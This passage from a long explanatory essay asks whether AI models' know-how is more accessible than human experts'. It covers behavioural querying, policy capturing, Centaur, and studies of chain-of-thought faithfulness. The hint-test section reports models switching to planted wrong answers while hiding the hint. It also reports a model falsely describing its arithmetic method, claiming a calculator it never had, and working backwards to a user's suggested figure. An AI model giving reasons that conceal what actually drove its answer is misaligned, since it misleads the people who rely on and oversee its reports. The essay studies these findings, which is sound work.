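Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this is good enough. He thinks the hidden part of human judgement is stable, fairly safe and much the same from person to person, because people evolved slowly and in similar surroundings. Machines vary much more, since engineers train them on different data for different goals. He mentions the fear of writers such as Nick Bostrom that an AI might carry out its instructions in a disastrous way that would not occur to a person. His more everyday worry is discrimination. People will go on being racist in ways that others have learned to look for, but a model may develop new forms of bias, hidden behind reasons that sound acceptable.

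A triage model could develop a bias that nobody intended. If it has learned to rely on arrival by ambulance, it will rank patients too low when they come from a district where people seldom call ambulances. Nurses don't have this bias, so a reviewer who knows how nurses are biased would not think to look for it.

Hill explains well why a long record with human experts doesn't transfer to a new machine, but he is less convincing about how safe human opacity is. Doctors and judges also have biases that went unnoticed for a long time, and familiarity may make a bias harder to see. His conclusion also depends on how well outsiders can search a model for strange behaviour, and they may be able to examine a model more thoroughly than a person.

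### Taking advice

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati raised a different problem in "Polanyi's revenge" (*Communications of the ACM*, 2021). By then, programs that learn from examples had mastered tasks such as recognising faces, but he thought researchers had gone too far by making machines learn from data even where people already had good rules to offer. One team had a system learn to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although its rules are simple. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to be told the company's procedures and insists on working them out by watching.

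Kambhampati complained that such a system can neither accept explicit knowledge nor share it. Because it develops its own representations from raw data, it has little vocabulary in common with doctors for explaining its decisions. In his example, surgical ink marks next to harmless moles easily misled a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma. A doctor could warn a student about the ink in one sentence but had no way to give the program that warning.

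The complaint still holds for a triage model that turns a row of numbers into five probabilities. If the hospital buys a blood-pressure cuff that reads high, engineers have to adjust the readings or retrain the model. Language models, by contrast, can follow new instructions after being trained on many examples of instructions and suitable responses. A doctor can now type that the new cuff reads ten points high, and a good current model will usually allow for it with the next patient. She can also paste in the hospital's triage manual, or ask for a rule and an example where it fails. Kambhampati considered it possible that systems built purely on learning would one day communicate through explicit knowledge, as people do, but he thought this was far off. Language models have since come a long way towards it, mainly by learning from text and examples.

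They have done more to help people give advice to a machine than to get know-how out of one. The doctor's note about the cuff is in the text the model is working from and doesn't change the weights, so she or the software has to supply it again in the next conversation. When asked how to triage chest pain, a language model can write a fluent page because it trained on textbooks, but that page may have little to do with whatever in the weights leads it to place a particular patient at level 2. Human experts have a similar weakness, since they too seem best at stating what they learned at school.

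### Fair standards and good teachers

Most of this dispute is about what a patient, a defendant or a job applicant is entitled to. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fairness, trust and the chance to contest a decision depend less on transparency than on being able to understand why the decision is correct. If a man triaged at level 4 waited four hours, the hospital could go through his chart with him and show that level 4 was right, or admit that it was wrong, without knowing how the nurse or the model arrived at it. If that is all he is owed, the nurse and the model can be held to the same standard, and both can meet it while remaining opaque.

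A trainee who wants to learn triage needs access to the skill itself, because a sound justification for one patient doesn't tell him what to notice about the next. Deciding what standard is fair for machines doesn't settle whether he can get that access. Hospitals might be right to demand more of a model because its mistakes are unfamiliar, as Hill argues, even if trainees found it easier to learn from than the nurse. They might also be right to hold both to the same rule even if trainees learned far more from one of them. Zerilli and colleagues compared people and machines mainly on the explanations they can offer, so even if they are right that the two are about equally opaque, the nurse and the model could still differ widely on the other six tests of access.

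## What can be learned by putting thousands of test cases to a model?

The triage nurse may be wrong about why she gave a man level 2, but a doctor can still test her with imaginary patients. He can test a model the same way with thousands of cases. Behavioural querying means putting many designed cases to a model and inferring from its answers what it responds to, without relying on its stated reasons. Psychologists used a version of it on human judges long before anyone tried it on a large neural network.

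### How behavioural querying works

Suppose an engineer wants to know what the hospital's triage model responds to. She picks ten facts about a patient that might matter, called cues, and turns each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient is over 70, has a pulse above 110 or came by ambulance.

The engineer then builds the cases. The smallest design takes one ordinary patient and changes one fact at a time, which needs only eleven cases but misses cues that matter in combination. Say the model's probability of level 1 or 2 is 0.10 for the ordinary patient, 0.20 if he is over 70 and 0.30 if his pulse is fast. If the two effects added up, a man over 70 with a fast pulse would get 0.40. The model might instead give him 0.70, and she can find that out only by testing that patient. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no facts takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases.

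She may also need to repeat each case. The triage model does the same arithmetic every time, so one run per case is enough. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so she would run each case several times and record how often the model gives each level. Each run needs a fresh conversation, because earlier cases can affect later answers.

Next she fits a simple formula to the answers:

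probability = b₀ + b₁ × old + b₂ × fast pulse + b₃ × (old × fast pulse) + …

Each cue counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. In the example, b₀ is 0.10, b₁ is 0.10, b₂ is 0.20, and b₃, the extra for having both cues, is 0.30. A doctor can read a short list of such numbers, but she can't read the weights.

Finally, the engineer checks the formula on cases she didn't use to fit it. If it gives the model's level on 190 out of 200, she has a good short description. She may learn from the ten misses which cue or combination she left out. She should also try the formula on real patients' records, which may not look much like her invented ones.

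At two minutes per case, a nurse would need about 34 hours to get through all 1,024 cases, while a model could finish them in minutes. But each extra yes-or-no cue doubles the number of cases, so thirty cues make about 1.07 billion. The nurse would need about 4,000 years to get through those, working day and night, and a language model that took one second per case would need 34 years. The triage model is small enough that it might get through a billion cases, but real cues like pulse take many values. Thirty cues with ten values each make 10³⁰ possible patients, too many for any computer to test.

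Engineers therefore have to use a sample. In 4,000 random patients described by thirty yes-or-no cues, any two given cues occur together about 1,000 times, enough to measure how they combine, but any ten given cues occur together only about four times. So a large sample shows how a model treats common cues and pairs of cues, but it can easily miss a rare exception, and much of what an experienced nurse knows beyond the textbook may consist of rare exceptions.

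### Policy capturing

From about 1960, psychologists used the same method on people and called it policy capturing. The studies that compared stockbrokers' stated weights with their actual ones relied on it. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether the formula it produces could replace the person.

Goldberg used ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. They saw only the patient's scores on 11 scales of a long personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced the ratings. He then used each formula to rate the patients and compared both sets of ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses.

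| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula built from one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Formula built from that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The formula beat the psychologist it came from in 25 of the 29 comparisons. The margin was usually small, but when Goldberg built the formulas from only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they still beat the psychologists 72 percent of the time.

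His explanation was that people have bad days. A bored, tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on Tuesday than on Monday, while a formula always gives it the same rating. But a formula that only adds things up loses any good judgement that doesn't fit into a weighted sum. Goldberg put the two effects into one equation:

Δ = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

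Here Δ is the formula's advantage over the psychologist. Rₛ is how closely the formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings, Rₑ is how well the best possible formula of this kind predicts the diagnosis, and G is how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with the best one. C is how well the part of the psychologist's judgement that the formula misses matches the part of the diagnosis that no such formula predicts. For the typical psychologist, Rₛ was 0.77, Rₑ 0.46, G 0.68 and C 0.08. The formula therefore gained about 0.07 by being consistent and lost about 0.05 by leaving out part of the psychologist's judgement.

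The lost 0.05 matters most to anyone who wants the psychologists' know-how, because they knew something useful that the formulas didn't capture. The formulas did better only because they also left out a slightly larger amount of error. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists removed much of the error but kept that extra judgement, and the average did better than the typical formula.

The best formula fitted to the diagnoses did better than any of the psychologists. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes a similar result from Meehl's 1954 review, in which formulas fitted to outcomes predicted them better than trained clinicians did. But the know-how in such formulas was found by fitting them to outcomes, and it shows nothing about what the clinicians were doing.

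Goldberg's results also suggest that questioning people takes less time than the 34 hours imply. When the effects of the cues roughly add together, 86 cases may be enough, and a nurse could judge those in an afternoon. A model's speed is most useful when cues combine in complicated ways.

### A cue that nobody had named

An engineer who makes a list of cues can only learn about the cues on it. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used a trained model to find cues that nobody had listed.

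Ludwig and Mullainathan studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk the defendant poses. They trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision from the police photograph alone. The jailing rate was 20.4 percentage points higher among the quarter of defendants the network rated most likely to be jailed than among the quarter it rated least likely. The gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. Sex, age, race, skin tone, facial traits that psychologists had studied (such as how trustworthy a face looks) and people's guesses about who would be jailed together accounted for only 22 percent of the variation in the network's predictions.

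To find out what else affected the network's predictions, the researchers needed pairs of faces that differed only in those features. They trained a second network to generate realistic police photographs. Starting from one of these, a program changed the face little by little in whichever direction raised the first network's prediction, while keeping to faces that the second network could generate. In one example, the predicted chance of jail rose from 13 percent to 41 percent over the series. Finding the right direction required the slopes of the prediction, which the researchers could calculate because they had the first network's weights. Someone who could only submit photographs and see the predictions would have found this much harder.

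They then showed 54 online participants 50 pairs each. The participants guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of jail, and the researchers told them the right answer each time and paid them for correct guesses. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67 percent of the time. When asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40 percent mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. The researchers repeated the procedure with a network trained on defendants matched for grooming. This time about 22 percent of the comments were about how wide or full the face was, a feature the researchers called "heavy-faced".

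People can see patterns in ink blots, so the researchers tested whether these two were real:

- They first ran the procedure on age, a cue they already understood. Participants picked the older face 97.8 percent of the time, and most of them named age or hair colour as the difference.
- They had 343 other people rate the grooming of the defendants in nearly 33,000 real photographs. The network predicted less jail for better-groomed defendants.
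- They compared the ratings with what judges had done. Judges jailed 23.3 percent of defendants overall. A defendant one standard deviation better groomed than average was 2.0 points less likely to go to jail, and one with a face fuller by the same measure was 2.8 points less likely.
- They asked participants to play the judge, using faces that they had altered at random. The participants jailed the less groomed and thinner-faced defendants more often.

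Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that none of this proves grooming sways real judges. Settling that would take an experiment in real courtrooms. The network also predicted only a small part of what judges do. The two new cues and the known ones together accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in its predictions, so people still can't name most of what it responds to.

The researchers also asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base their decisions on. They mentioned criminal records and judges' misunderstandings of the law, but the only feature of a defendant's appearance they mentioned was race. After looking at photographs, a few mentioned grooming, and one mentioned something like a heavy face. This suggests that the network had revealed a pattern that people working in the courts had not put into words. However, the researchers did not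 ask the judges, who might have known about it.

The staff also guessed which of two defendants a judge had jailed. They did about as well as the network, and combining their guesses with its predictions accounted for roughly twice as much of the variation in the decisions as either did alone. The result is uncertain because there were only 360 guesses, but it suggests that the staff responded to things in the photographs that the network had not picked up.

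### Centaur and the readable theory

A model trained on people's choices can also help researchers improve a theory about those people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) took Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model from Meta, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. They tested the resulting model, also named Centaur, by having it predict the choices of participants left out of the training.

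Binz and colleagues scored the predictions with the same loss that the triage model's engineers used, where lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, the psychologists' own specialised models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, and 0.56 to about 57 percent. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments they compared.

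Centaur's weights are no easier to read than Llama's, so an accurate prediction from it doesn't explain why anyone made a choice. But its predictions can show psychologists which choices a readable theory should have been able to predict. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this on an experiment in which people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated as good or bad.

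They started by asking DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, to explain the participants' behaviour. It suggested, among other things, that people count the good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. A formula based on this suggestion fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of misfit on which lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so the formula clearly left some of the behaviour unexplained.

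They then listed the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula predicted badly. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. People apparently didn't switch cleanly from counting to following the best expert, so Binz and colleagues blended the two:

weights on the four experts = σ × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (1, 1, 1, 1)

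The first set of numbers gives the most weight to the most reliable expert, the second weights all four equally, and σ, which runs from 0 to 1, sets how much the first set counts in the blend. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the third and fourth like product B. Simple counting puts B ahead by two to one. With σ at 0.7, A scores 1 and B about 0.86, so A wins. With σ at 0.3, B wins. The blended formula, which fits on one line, scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

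This is an attractive way to get know-how out of a model because anyone can test the final formula directly on people, without having to trust Centaur. Binz and colleagues had not yet tested it on new participants, since they chose the blend after looking at the same choices they used to score it. They had also shown only one example, with fewer than a hundred participants. The method has still become part of the case for such models. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), for instance, describes refining a readable model step by step until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur.

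Critics question how much of Centaur's success comes from an understanding of people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that the training data may contain regularities that contribute to it. For example, each transcript includes a participant's whole run of choices, so if people in some experiment mostly repeat their last choice, a model can do well by continuing the run. Binz and colleagues did run some harder tests. When Centaur played a whole gambling game using its own earlier choices, it scored about as well as people and explored the options about as much. In a set of economic games, it predicted human players correctly 64 percent of the time but artificial players with matching statistics only 35 percent. A more direct test would be to delete the task description and see whether the predictions get worse. If they hardly changed, the model would have been using little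 besides the run of choices.

There may also be a simpler way to get a readable theory. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports on GeCCo, a 2025 system in which a language model, with no further training on human choices, writes candidate theories as short computer programs. These programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best models psychologists had written by hand.

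### What copying adds

A hospital can start each test case with a fresh copy of the same model, so no case affects the next. It can't do this with a nurse. If she has just read about three heart attacks, she may be quicker to suspect a fourth, and by the five-hundredth case she will be tired and may recognise a patient from the day before. A researcher can shuffle the cases and give her breaks, which spreads these effects out but doesn't remove them.

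The hospital can also compare two versions of a model on the same cases. Suppose the engineers retrain the triage model after the ambulance service changes its rules. They can run the same 1,024 patients through both versions and list every patient whose level has changed. If there are sixty, all arrivals by ambulance, a doctor could read through them in an hour and object to any that look wrong. Nobody could compare the nurse before and after a training course in this way, because she might remember some of her answers from the first test.

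Engineers can also compare the triage model with an altered version. They might train one without the ambulance field and see which patients it ranks differently. If many change rank, the original was relying on that field, even if none of the nurses intended it to.

These comparisons need the model version to stay the same. A hospital that keeps its own model can ensure this, but a company that offers a model as an online service may change it without warning or restrict this kind of testing in its terms.

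Goldberg's 29 psychologists did better together because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. Averaging 29 copies of one language model evens out its random word choices, but not errors that all the copies share, such as underrating patients who walk in.

### Where the method goes wrong

The triage model takes a row of numbers, but a language model needs a description, and it may give different levels for "pulse 120" and "his heart is racing at 120". If the engineer writes "elderly gentleman" for the old patients and "male, 35" for the young ones, she can't tell whether the model is responding to age or to her wording. She can get around this by writing each case in several ways and treating the wording as one more cue. In a related test, Centaur, whose training transcripts included a task about spaceships, predicted people's choices better than a specialised model when the task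 was about magic carpets instead, with a loss of 0.51 against 0.61. This is encouraging about new stories, but the people in that experiment had read the new story too, so it doesn't show that a model would treat one patient the same way under two descriptions.

A complete set of 1,024 patients will include some who couldn't exist, such as a man who is unconscious and walked in. The triage model's training records contain no such patient, but it will still assign him a level, and that answer will distort the formula. Ludwig and Mullainathan had the same problem with faces. When they let a program freely change a photograph to raise the age that a network predicted, the picture stopped looking like a face, so they needed the second network to keep the changes realistic. An engineer can avoid most impossible patients by starting from real records and changing one or two facts at a time. But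 then she learns less about cues that nearly always occur together, because realistic cases seldom separate them.

She can also miss a cue because she never thought to vary it. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that other researchers had found that football losses influence judges' decisions. They write that an algorithm could have discovered this only if somebody had thought to combine court records with news archives. Their own procedure doesn't need a list of cues, but it can't reveal a feature that the second network can't draw.

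Knowing what to vary takes skill. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2022 interview in The Gradient, the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler said he learns from programs that play far better than any human by having them play many games from one position. He tries one scenario after another until he can extract a lesson, such as that a player has to exchange queens there. He found that software explaining positions in words mixed one very good insight with about fifty irrelevant ones. A beginner could run the same games but might not recognise the lesson in them.

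The most important cue missing from the triage model may be the colour of a patient's skin. The nurse's records never included it, so the engineer has no field to vary, and no number of queries could reveal its effect. The engineer could instead show the nurse photographs of the same patient with grey and with pink skin and see whether the triage level changed. After the nurse retires, the hospital can only query what the model learned from the records.

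A formula can fit the answers well without describing how the model, or the person, arrives at them. Psychologists called Goldberg's kind of formula "paramorphic", meaning roughly that it reproduces a judgement but not the process behind it. He cites a 1961 experiment in which people learned a complicated rule involving the size, shape and colour of objects. One participant's judgements had a correlation of 0.84 with the right answers, and a formula that added up the three cues, fitted to those judgements, reached 0.89, even though the experimenters had deliberately chosen a rule that wasn't additive. Someone who had only the formula would have thought the rule was simpler than it was.

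The formula's errors are tolerable for a doctor who only wants to predict which level the triage model will give. They are a bigger problem for a trainee who studies the formula to learn triage, because the patients it gets wrong may well be the ones who take the most skill to classify.

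## Do a model's stated reasons match its real ones better than an expert's do?

A formula may predict which level a model will give, but a doctor usually wants to know why this man got level 4. If the hospital uses a language model, the doctor can ask it, as he would ask the nurse, and it will answer in fluent sentences. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The small triage model can do neither, so in this respect its know-how is less accessible than the nurse's.

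Researchers can check a language model's stated reasons more strictly than a person's, because they can rerun the model with one fact changed, or alter something inside it and see whether its account changes too. The results so far are mixed. After some training, models have been about as accurate as people at their best in reporting how they weigh simple factors. But they often leave out cues that changed their answers, and, like experts, they can give a textbook account of a skill they perform differently.

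### The hint test

Usually nobody knows what really drove a decision, so researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by planting a cause of their own. Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 patients through a language model and records the levels. She then runs them again with one line added, which says that the consultant on duty favours a certain level. For each patient, she picks a level that is wrong and differs from the model's first answer. The model now gives the consultant's level for 260 patients, and 156 of those 260 explanations include his opinion as a reason.

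faithfulness rate = switches whose explanation admits the hint ÷ all switches = 156 ÷ 260 = 0.60

In the other 104 cases, the model might write that it chose level 4 because the patient's pulse is steady, but his pulse was just as steady when it chose level 2. The engineer learns nothing from the 740 patients whose level didn't follow the hint, since the model may have ignored it. She also has to allow for the model sometimes changing its answer by chance. If 20 of the 260 would have switched anyway, and none of those 20 explanations mentions the consultant, the rate among switches the hint caused is 156 ÷ 240, or 0.65.

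*Lie to Me* (Young 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that suggested answers swayed language models whose reasoning never mentioned them. Young reports that Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions in 2025. When a hint influenced its answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

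Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions drawn from a broad academic and professional test and a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The five hints added as text changed the answer 10,276 times, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by the stricter grader | Acknowledged, by the phrase search and panel |
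|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question labels this as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The last two columns differ because the graders applied different criteria. The stricter grader, another language model, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method counted any chain of thought in which a program found a phrase such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three models judged the rest. Nearly every chain of thought seems to have mentioned the professor, but by the stricter count only about half openly relied on his opinion. A doctor reading one that didn't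 would see that the model had been given the consultant's opinion, but would still believe that the pulse had determined the answer.

Acknowledgement rates varied even more between models than between hints. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9 percent of the hints that had changed its answers, while ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7 percent. Size had little to do with it, since two models with 32 billion weights each scored 81.0 and 56.3 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly double its earlier 39. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the grader as well as on the model, and a rate of 25 or 70 percent does not measure the share of a model's reasons that are true.

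Young ran each question only once without a hint, so chance may account for part of the lowest rate. A sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to first place among the options, yet a switch followed in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance produced 186 of the 650 switches in the first row of the table, and none of those explanations mentioned the hint, the true rate there would be about 50 percent instead of 35.5.

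A reader who sees only a model's final answer learns less about its reasons than one who also sees its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) covers 10,506 cases in which models followed a hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4 percent of them, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and in 11.8 percent they appeared in neither. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, but they may simply have been brief, because the prompt told them to select one answer and did not ask for their reasons.

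The nearest human case is Maier's two-cord puzzle, in which most people did not credit the hint for their solution. Models seem to acknowledge hints more often, but they had the hint in writing and recorded their reasoning as they worked, so Ericsson and Simon would have expected the difference.

These studies use artificial hints, so they are weak evidence about know-how in a hospital. A model might mention a misleading note about the answer key because it looks suspicious. The nurse's know-how consists of helpful cues, such as grey skin, and there are signs that models mention helpful cues least. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) similarly concludes that models use hints as shortcuts, which makes their answers more accurate and their explanations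 less faithful. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) comes closer to professional work by adding hints to medical questions, some pointing to the right option and some to a wrong one. But each hint is still a sentence that names an option, and clinical experience doesn't come in that form.

### Adding 36 and 59

A trainee cares less about planted hints than about whether a model can describe how it does a task it is good at. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds with the way it actually adds. They split the model's internal activity into "features", pieces that each respond to something recognisable, and traced which features led to which as it worked out 36 + 59.

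Some features estimated the size of the answer. The first number was near 36 and the second near 60, so the sum was somewhere near 92. Others dealt only with the last digits, and acted like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found no sign that it had used this method, which children learn at school. They attributed the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills in different ways. It learned to add because training pushed it towards correct digits, and it learned to explain addition by imitating text in which people explain it. Neither kind of learning requires the explanation to match the method the model uses.

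The researchers also had some evidence that they had found the real method. The features for a 6 and a 9 worked in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For example, they helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 had appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced them with the features for two 9s, the model predicted 1998 instead.

This case is one of the closest to the nurse's in the evidence on stated reasons. The skill is real and well practised, nobody planted anything, and the model's account of its method is false, though it would be excellent advice for a child. An expert who judges a patient at a glance and then recites the manual makes the same kind of mistake, but nobody can trace her nerve cells to show it. The case covers only one skill in one fairly small model, and the tool used to study it misses part of what goes on inside.

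The model's explanation of its addition came after the answer, but a chain of thought comes before the answer and may be part of the calculation. The researchers gave the same model a problem that required the square root of 0.64. Internally, it did work out the root of 64, and it reached the right answer even when the user suggested another. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. In another version, the cosine had to be multiplied by 5, and the user said he had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the product 4, and the researchers could trace the 0.8 back to the user's figure. When they changed his figure, the model's steps changed to arrive at the new one.

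The researchers also tried a few medical cases. In one, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had pain under her right ribs, a headache and high blood pressure, and the model had to name one more symptom to ask about. It chose disturbed vision and explained that she probably had preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active inside the model before the word appeared anywhere. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, which would point to a problem with the bile ducts or gallbladder, so in this case the stated reason was the real one. In a less clear case, a tired man with swollen ankles, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against another. They described all of these as simple textbook cases, which are also the kind human experts explain best.

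### Reporting how much each fact counts

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their test was much like Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant test and also included the outsider's guess. They first gave the models preferences that nobody could guess.

They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Their Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos, which differed in five ways, including ceiling height and floor area. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute, and the character always chose the option with the higher total:

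score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ describe the condo and w₁ to w₅ are Macbeth's weights. He was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character and never showed them the weights. This resembles training a model on the nurse's decisions, except that the researchers knew the rule behind them.

They then had the models make 5,000 new choices and worked out from these how heavily the models actually weighed each attribute, as Goldberg had done with his psychologists. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each one. The stated and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Copies without the training on choices served as outsiders, and their guesses correlated with the actual weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models' answers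 therefore contained information about their own choices that common sense couldn't supply.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for about 29 percent (0.54²) of the variation in the actual weights. To raise the correlation, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for new characters whose tastes the models had to imagine, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Common sense could have contributed to the reports on these new characters, because their tastes weren't random.

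Plunkett and colleagues point out that the highest correlation anyone has found between people's stated and actual weights is about 0.80, and conclude that the trained models are about as accurate as people. This is the most direct comparison of people and models on stated reasons, but the two figures come from separate experiments, and other studies of people have found much lower correlations. The models had also practised with the right answers, which the people may not have done. Neither figure comes from experts at work. A hospital could run a fairer test by having its nurses and a model judge the same 200 patients, calculating the weights behind each set of judgements, and then asking the nurses, the model and an outsider what those weights were.

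Plunkett and colleagues also did not test how the models came to describe the tastes correctly. Training on the choices may have taught the models to describe Macbeth's taste as a side effect, without introspection. This hardly matters for the hospital if the description is right. A more serious limit is that each taste was a simple sum of factors, and the nurse's judgement of an old man with a fast pulse may not be.

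### Detecting a planted concept

A correct report doesn't prove that a model has access to its own workings. A language model can state that it is a neural network because its training text said so. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore asked for more. The report has to be accurate, it has to change if the internal state changes, and the model must not have picked it up by reading its own earlier words. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested this by altering the internal state directly:

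1. He recorded a Claude model's internal activity when the prompt was "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. The remainder is a list of numbers that stands for "dust".
2. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one. In the version of the prompt printed in a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), it also learns that half of the trials are controls with nothing injected.
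3. He added the numbers for "dust" to the model's activity as it replied.
4. Another model graded the reply. It counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and did the reporting before it used the word.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength for the injection. It never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. He also asked it unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the injections did not make it more likely to say yes.

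So the model's reports can depend on what is happening inside it, but they failed four times out of five. In one trial with "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 replies in 50 suggested it had noticed the injection. He also injected random numbers that stood for no known concept. The model noticed these in 9 trials out of 100, but the concepts it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern. It may have been right that something was there but made up what it was, as a shopper might feel sure of her preference and invent the reason.

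This set-up is as artificial as a planted hint, since nobody injects concepts into a model that is triaging patients. Noticing the word "dust" is also very different from describing how one judges chest pain.

### Practised skills that run without report

Anthropic later looked for the part of a model's activity that it can report. A summary of the work, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), appeared in July 2026 alongside the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer of the network, they measured how much a small change in the activity there would, on average, change the activity at the end of the network, at the current word and at later ones:

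J = average over 1,000 texts of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

Multiplying the model's current activity by J and passing the result through the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity would, on average, lead the model to use. The researchers call these patterns of activity the "J-space". At any moment it contains only a few dozen concepts, and more than nine-tenths of the model's activity lies outside it.

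They altered these patterns and showed that the model's reports come from them. They asked the model to think of a sport without naming it, and "soccer" came top of the list. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby.

The experiment most relevant to know-how used a passage of Spanish. The researchers replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. Its ability to write Spanish did not depend on the concept it used to talk about Spanish, so it would misdescribe what it was doing while still doing it well.

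Ericsson and Simon thought that people, too, become less able to report the steps of a skill as they practise it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed all of these patterns, the model almost entirely lost its ability to reason in several steps, but it could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A language model that reasons its way to a rare diagnosis may therefore be able to report the steps, while one that assigns a triage level at once may not. This is a guess, because the researchers did not test triage or any other professional judgement. Their method is also approximate. It mainly finds concepts that fit into a single item of the model's vocabulary, so it could miss one like "looks worse than his numbers".

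### Mistakes, rationalizations and concealment

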